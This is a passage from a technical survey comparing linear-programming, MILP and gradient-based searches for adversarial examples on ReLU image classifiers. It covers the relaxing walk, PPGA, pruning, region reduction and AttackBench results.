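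Neither paper accepts a budget slightly smaller than the verified one as guaranteed. The size of the rounding error depends on the network and the input, and Jin and colleagues describe a linear classifier that they could still attack after reducing the certified distance by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value lies between them. On random linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success rate to zero.

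For a neural network, the bounds must also account for rounding in the software that runs it. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to widely spaced values, so that rounding to the nearest allowed value removes the rounding error. Binarised networks are an extreme case, and verifiers designed for them can give exact answers.

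## Linear-programming steps and gradient steps on larger networks

Operations researchers have compared linear-programming steps with gradient steps for maximising the output of a ReLU network over a bounded set of inputs. This problem arises, for example, when the network approximates a cost or a chemical process that is hard to write down. Attacking a classifier is the special case where the output is the negative margin and the bounded set is the set of inputs allowed by the perturbation budget.

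The program for one region then minimises the margin, so it is always feasible. The search fails if the lowest margin it has found is still positive when it stops.

Most of these experiments maximise the output of networks with random, untrained weights, so they are not attacks. Two sets of tests attack trained classifiers, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but neither includes a gradient attack for comparison.

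### Two ways to leave a region

Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, begin with a random search. They pick random inputs, solve an LP for the best point in the linear region around each one, and keep the best result. With enough samples this approaches the true maximum, but the number needed depends on the size of the region that contains the maximum. If that region fills a thousandth of the input set, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of hitting it.

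The second method continues from an LP solution if its value is reasonably close to the best so far. The solution often lies on one or more boundaries between regions, where some units receive an input of exactly zero and could count as either on or off. The method gives each of those units an on/off variable, fixes all the others, and solves a small MILP, which searches every region that touches the solution. It repeats this step until no touching region contains a better point, so it always ends at a local optimum.

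Croce and Hein rejected moving to a neighbouring region because too many regions can meet at one point. An MILP solver doesn't have to check these regions one at a time, and it needs only ten on/off variables for a point where ten region boundaries meet. But the solution of a linear program with n inputs usually lies at a corner where n constraints hold exactly, so with 1,000 inputs, hundreds of region boundaries could meet there.

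Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, avoid the MILP with a method they call a relaxing walk:

1. Solve the relaxed LP over the whole input set and take the input from its solution as the starting point.
2. Run the network on this input and solve the LP for its region.
3. If the result is better, move past it in the same direction by another 1% of the distance just travelled. This normally lands in the next region. Return to step 2.
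4. If the result is no better, end this walk. Choose a unit, force it into the opposite state in the relaxed LP, and solve again to get a new starting point. Return to step 2.

In step 4, the method favours units whose relaxed on/off variable is far from their real state. If flipping a unit makes the relaxed LP infeasible, the method undoes the flip and tries another.

Network A has margin 1 − 0.5x − 2 relu(x − 0.5), and the budget is 1. From x = 0, the LP for the starting region returns x = 0.5, on the region's boundary, where the margin is 0.75. The relaxing walk then steps to 0.505, solves the LP for the second region, and reaches x = 1, where the margin is −0.5. Perakis and Tsiourvas would instead let the unit that receives zero at x = 0.5 be either active or inactive and solve one MILP over both regions, which also returns x = 1. FGSM reaches x = 1 in a single step.

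The relaxed LP matters when the best direction at the original input leads away from the adversarial examples. In the earlier interval-gradient example, the margin is 1 + 0.1x − 2 relu(x − 0.2) and the budget is 1. A walk from x = 0 goes to x = −1 and stops there, as PGD does. The relaxed LP covers both linear regions and its solution is x = 1, where the margin is −0.5, so the relaxing walk starts from an adversarial example.

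The walk enters only one of the regions that touch each solution, so it can stop even when another contains a better point. Tong and colleagues accept this because gradients usually change little between neighbouring regions, so a direction that has helped so far will probably keep helping. Gradient attacks also depend on this when they cross many regions. The length of the extra step is a compromise, since a longer step may skip a small region and a shorter one may fail to leave the current region because of rounding.

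### What the relaxing walk achieved

Tong and colleagues first maximised the output of 90 random networks, with one hour for each. The networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs and one to three hidden layers of 100 or 500 units. The relaxing walk's best output was at least 1% higher than that of Perakis and Tsiourvas's method on 64.4% of the networks, and at least 1% lower on 12.2%. The walk did better with 100 or 1,000 inputs and 500 units per layer. With 10 inputs the two methods were about equal, except on four networks where the solver failed on the relaxed LP.

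The difference comes from the cost of each step. This table shows the average number of local searches that each method completed in an hour:

| Hidden layers × units | Walk, 10 inputs | MILP steps, 10 inputs | Walk, 1,000 inputs | MILP steps, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 2,882 | 2,562 | 135 | 100 |
| 2 × 100 | 429 | 230 | 56 | 12 |
| 3 × 500 | 11.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The walk also did better than the commercial solver Gurobi run on the MILP for the whole network. The walk was at least 1% ahead on 55.1% of the networks, and Gurobi was at least 1% ahead on 12.4%. Gurobi performed well on networks with one hidden layer, even with 1,000 inputs. On the widest and deepest networks, it found no feasible solution within the hour, although running the network on any allowed input would provide one.

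Tong and colleagues also tried an attack on 50 MNIST images, using a classifier with two hidden layers of 500 units and an accuracy of 97.04%. They limited the sum of all pixel changes to 5, enough to turn five black pixels white or to change all 784 pixels by about 0.006. For each image, the search targeted one likely wrong label and could run for up to an hour.

The relaxing walk did better than Gurobi by at least 1% on 68% of the images, and Gurobi did better by that margin on 30%. On five images, the walk found an adversarial example and Gurobi did not. This is good evidence that the walk finds adversarial examples sooner than an exact solver on a network of this size. But the test did not include a gradient attack, so PGD might have found the same examples in seconds.

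### Gradient steps on deeper and wider networks

In December 2025, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, replaced the LP with gradient steps. Their basic method, PPGA (perturbed projected gradient ascent), repeats this update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + γ∇f(xᵗ)).

Here f is the output to maximise, γ is the learning rate, and Π returns the point to the allowed set. PPGA is much like PGD, except that PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, while PPGA takes steps proportional to the gradient. When the improvements become too small, PPGA restarts from a random point near the best input so far.

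Gradient steps take much less computation than linear-programming steps. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. For a network with n inputs and d hidden layers of m units, this is on the order of dm² + nm operations, roughly the number of weights. The largest networks in the study have 1,000 inputs and eight hidden layers of 10,000 units, or about 710 million weights.

The LP for one region of the same network has 80,000 sign constraints. Writing them all in terms of the 1,000 inputs takes about 1,000 times as much work as a forward pass, before the solver starts. Keeping the units' values as extra unknowns avoids this work, but then all 710 million weights appear in the LP as coefficients. In the worst case, the running time of a simplex solver also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

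An LP finds the best point in a region in one solve, whereas a gradient method may take many steps to cross the same region. This advantage is smaller on large networks because their regions tend to be small. The best point is usually nearby, and one gradient step can cross many regions.

The second method, PPGA_LR, uses the regions to choose its step length. It calculates the distance to the next wall in the direction of the gradient and treats the regions beyond as about that long. The target number of regions to cross is one divided by the gradient's length. If the ordinary step would cross fewer, PPGA_LR takes a longer one. Suppose the gradient has length 0.01, the learning rate is 1, and the next wall is 0.0005 away. The ordinary step has length 0.01 and would cross about 20 regions. The target is 100 regions, so PPGA_LR takes a step of 0.05.

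Tong and colleagues compared both methods with the 2024 LP walk on 36 network sizes, using 20 random networks of each size. The networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs and two, four, six or eight hidden layers of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units. Each run had two hours on one processor core.

The LP walk did best on the three smallest combinations of depth and width, and the gradient methods did best on larger networks. With two hidden layers, PPGA_LR did worse than PPGA, but with six or eight it was the best method. PPGA_LR and PPGA were equal with 10 inputs, and PPGA_LR was clearly better with 100 or 1,000. The LP walk did comparatively better as the time limit rose from 30 minutes to two hours, which suggests that it struggles on larger networks partly because it can't finish enough steps in the time allowed.

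The two hours don't include the time spent tuning the gradient methods. For each method and network size, Tong and colleagues tried 45 settings on five other networks for five minutes each, which comes to about 19 hours per combination of method and size. Someone attacking thousands of images on one classifier could tune once for all of them, but for a single search, tuning would take most of the time.

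Tong and colleagues chose random weights so that the networks would represent many different functions, which they consider more representative. All of these runs search a whole box for the highest possible output, whereas an attacker searches a small set around one image and can stop as soon as the margin reaches zero. A method that finds a slightly higher output may therefore have no advantage in an attack.

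Part of PPGA_LR's advantage comes from a problem that standard attacks already avoid. In these random networks, the gradient shrinks with depth, so PPGA's steps shrink too. On one network with six hidden layers of 1,000 units, PPGA didn't converge well with learning rates of 5 or 50, while PPGA_LR did well with a rate of 5. A max-norm PGD step has the same size however small the gradient is. The study therefore doesn't show how the LP walk would compare with PGD, even on random networks.

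### Solving a smaller network instead

Another way to keep the programs solvable is to simplify the network first. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) attack a pruned copy of the network, with the weights closest to zero set to exactly zero. They search the copy with an MILP solver and run the original network on each candidate it finds. They stop when the original network scores the target label higher than the original label, so any example the method returns is adversarial for that network.

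They tested this on 160 problems, using small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers with two or four hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The budget for the sum of pixel changes was between 4.5 and 5.5, and each search had 300 seconds. The table shows how often the pruned copy led to an adversarial example sooner than solving the original MILP:

| Weights removed | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
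| No retraining | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Retraining, time not counted | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |

Retraining helped at the higher pruning rates, but it took so long that solving the original problem was generally faster. Without retraining, the most heavily pruned copies were barely more accurate than random guessing, yet they still led to adversarial examples. A copy only has to produce promising inputs, because each one is then tested on the original network.

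Heavy pruning also made more searches time out without finding an example. On MNIST, removing a small share of the weights led to fewer timeouts than solving the original MILP. The best pruning rate therefore depends on whether speed or the number of examples found matters more.

Even if the solver finishes and finds no adversarial example for the pruned copy, the original network may still have one. For example, network C has margin 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 4 relu(x₁ − 0.3). Removing its smallest weight, 0.5, leaves 1 − x₁ + 4 relu(x₁ − 0.3), which never falls below 0.7. If the MILP for the pruned network requires the margin to reach zero, it is infeasible at every budget, but the original network has an adversarial example at a distance of 1.4.

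In runs that again were not attacks, Pham and colleagues also maximised the outputs of random networks, allowing 600 seconds for each. Removing 95% of the weights gave a better result on 82.2% of the networks with five hidden layers but on only 24.4% of those with two. In their attack experiments, they compared the pruned copies only with Gurobi on the original network, so it remains unclear whether pruning makes an MILP search competitive with PGD.

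Plate and colleagues reduce the number of linear regions directly. They run the network on a large sample of inputs and look for units that are nearly always off or on, by default on at least 90% of the sample. If a small change to a unit's constant would keep it in that state on the whole sample, they make the change. They then remove the units that are always off and fix the on/off variables of those that are always on. They also merge units that behave almost identically and adjust the next layer's constants to correct the average error. On one small random network, this reduced the number of regions from 107 to 44.

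Their tests optimise a standard test function and models of chemical processes with at most seven inputs, so they are not attacks. The gains vary widely. For the test function, region reduction cut the average solving time from 147 to 49 seconds, but computing tighter bounds for the original network's units had the same effect without changing the network. Using both cut the time to 20 seconds.

Region reduction helped more with a model of biomass gasification, which had eight hidden layers of 30 units. The solver finished none of the five original networks within two hours, even with tighter bounds. It finished all five reduced networks, in an average of 154 seconds including the reduction, or 53 seconds with tighter bounds. When Plate and colleagues ran the original networks on the solutions from the reduced ones, the results were about 0.5% better than those the solver had found on the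 originals within the time limit. Reduction helped little with networks trained to have small weights, because the original problems were already quick to solve.

The solutions carried over well to the original network in these tests, but an attack would still need to check each candidate there, as Pham and colleagues do, because region reduction is accurate for typical inputs and adversarial examples may be atypical. For instance, an adversarial example might switch on a unit that is off for 95% of the sample. If region reduction has removed that unit, the search could miss the example.

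### Gradient attacks on full-size image classifiers

The largest classifier Tong and colleagues attacked with their walk has 1,000 hidden units. The evidence on full-size image classifiers comes mainly from gradient attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 such attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, most of them trained to be robust. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

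The benchmark scores an attack by its optimality, which compares its perturbations with the smallest ones that any attack in the benchmark found. Suppose the smallest perturbations for three images have sizes 2, 4 and 10. Each image is scored by how far the attack's perturbation falls below the largest of these sizes, 10, so the best possible total is (10 − 2) + (10 − 4) + (10 − 10) = 14. An attack that needs 5 and 7 for the first two images and fails on the third gets (10 − 5) + (10 − 7) + 0 = 8, for an optimality of 8/14, or 57%.

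These are some of the average results on CIFAR-10 in the max norm:

| Attack | Optimality |
|---|---|
| APGD, aimed at several wrong labels in turn | 97.6% |
| APGD | 97.5% |
| BIM, many small FGSM steps | 94.6% |
| FGSM | 62.9% |
| DeepFool, worst implementation | 46.8% |

FGSM trails the best attack by almost 35 percentage points, even though Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest step size at which it worked. Trying several step sizes helps in cases like network B but not in those like network C. FGSM failed on 2.4% of the images even with no limit on the budget. Taking small steps and recomputing the gradient, as BIM does, closes most of the gap. FGSM is faster, though, taking 8 seconds compared with 626 for the best attack.

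Nearly all the top attacks in the benchmark normalise or project the gradient, so their step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. PPGA_LR adapts its steps for similar reasons, but by measuring the distance to a wall.

An attack's implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD had an optimality of 97% in the max norm, while the original code had 39.1%. The two versions use different losses by default. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. These differences and errors make it harder to interpret an unusually weak baseline, such as FGSM's single success on 10,000 images in the 2016 study.

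AttackBench includes only gradient attacks, and Cinà and colleagues leave gradient-free ones to future work. The shortest perturbations in the benchmark therefore come from gradient attacks, and none is a proven minimum. If every attack misses a closer adversarial example, the optimality scores won't reflect it. A search through linear regions could find one, as Croce and colleagues' random region search did on MNIST. That search has also run on a large CIFAR-10 network, but it hardly scales to ImageNet classifiers.

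One of the four ImageNet classifiers in AttackBench is a vision transformer. Pham and colleagues note that vision transformers have used GELUs, smooth relatives of the ReLU, from the start. A network with smooth units has no linear regions for an LP to search exactly, though gradient attacks can still run on it directly. Replacing each GELU with a ReLU would give an approximate network with linear regions, but any adversarial example found there would need checking on the original.
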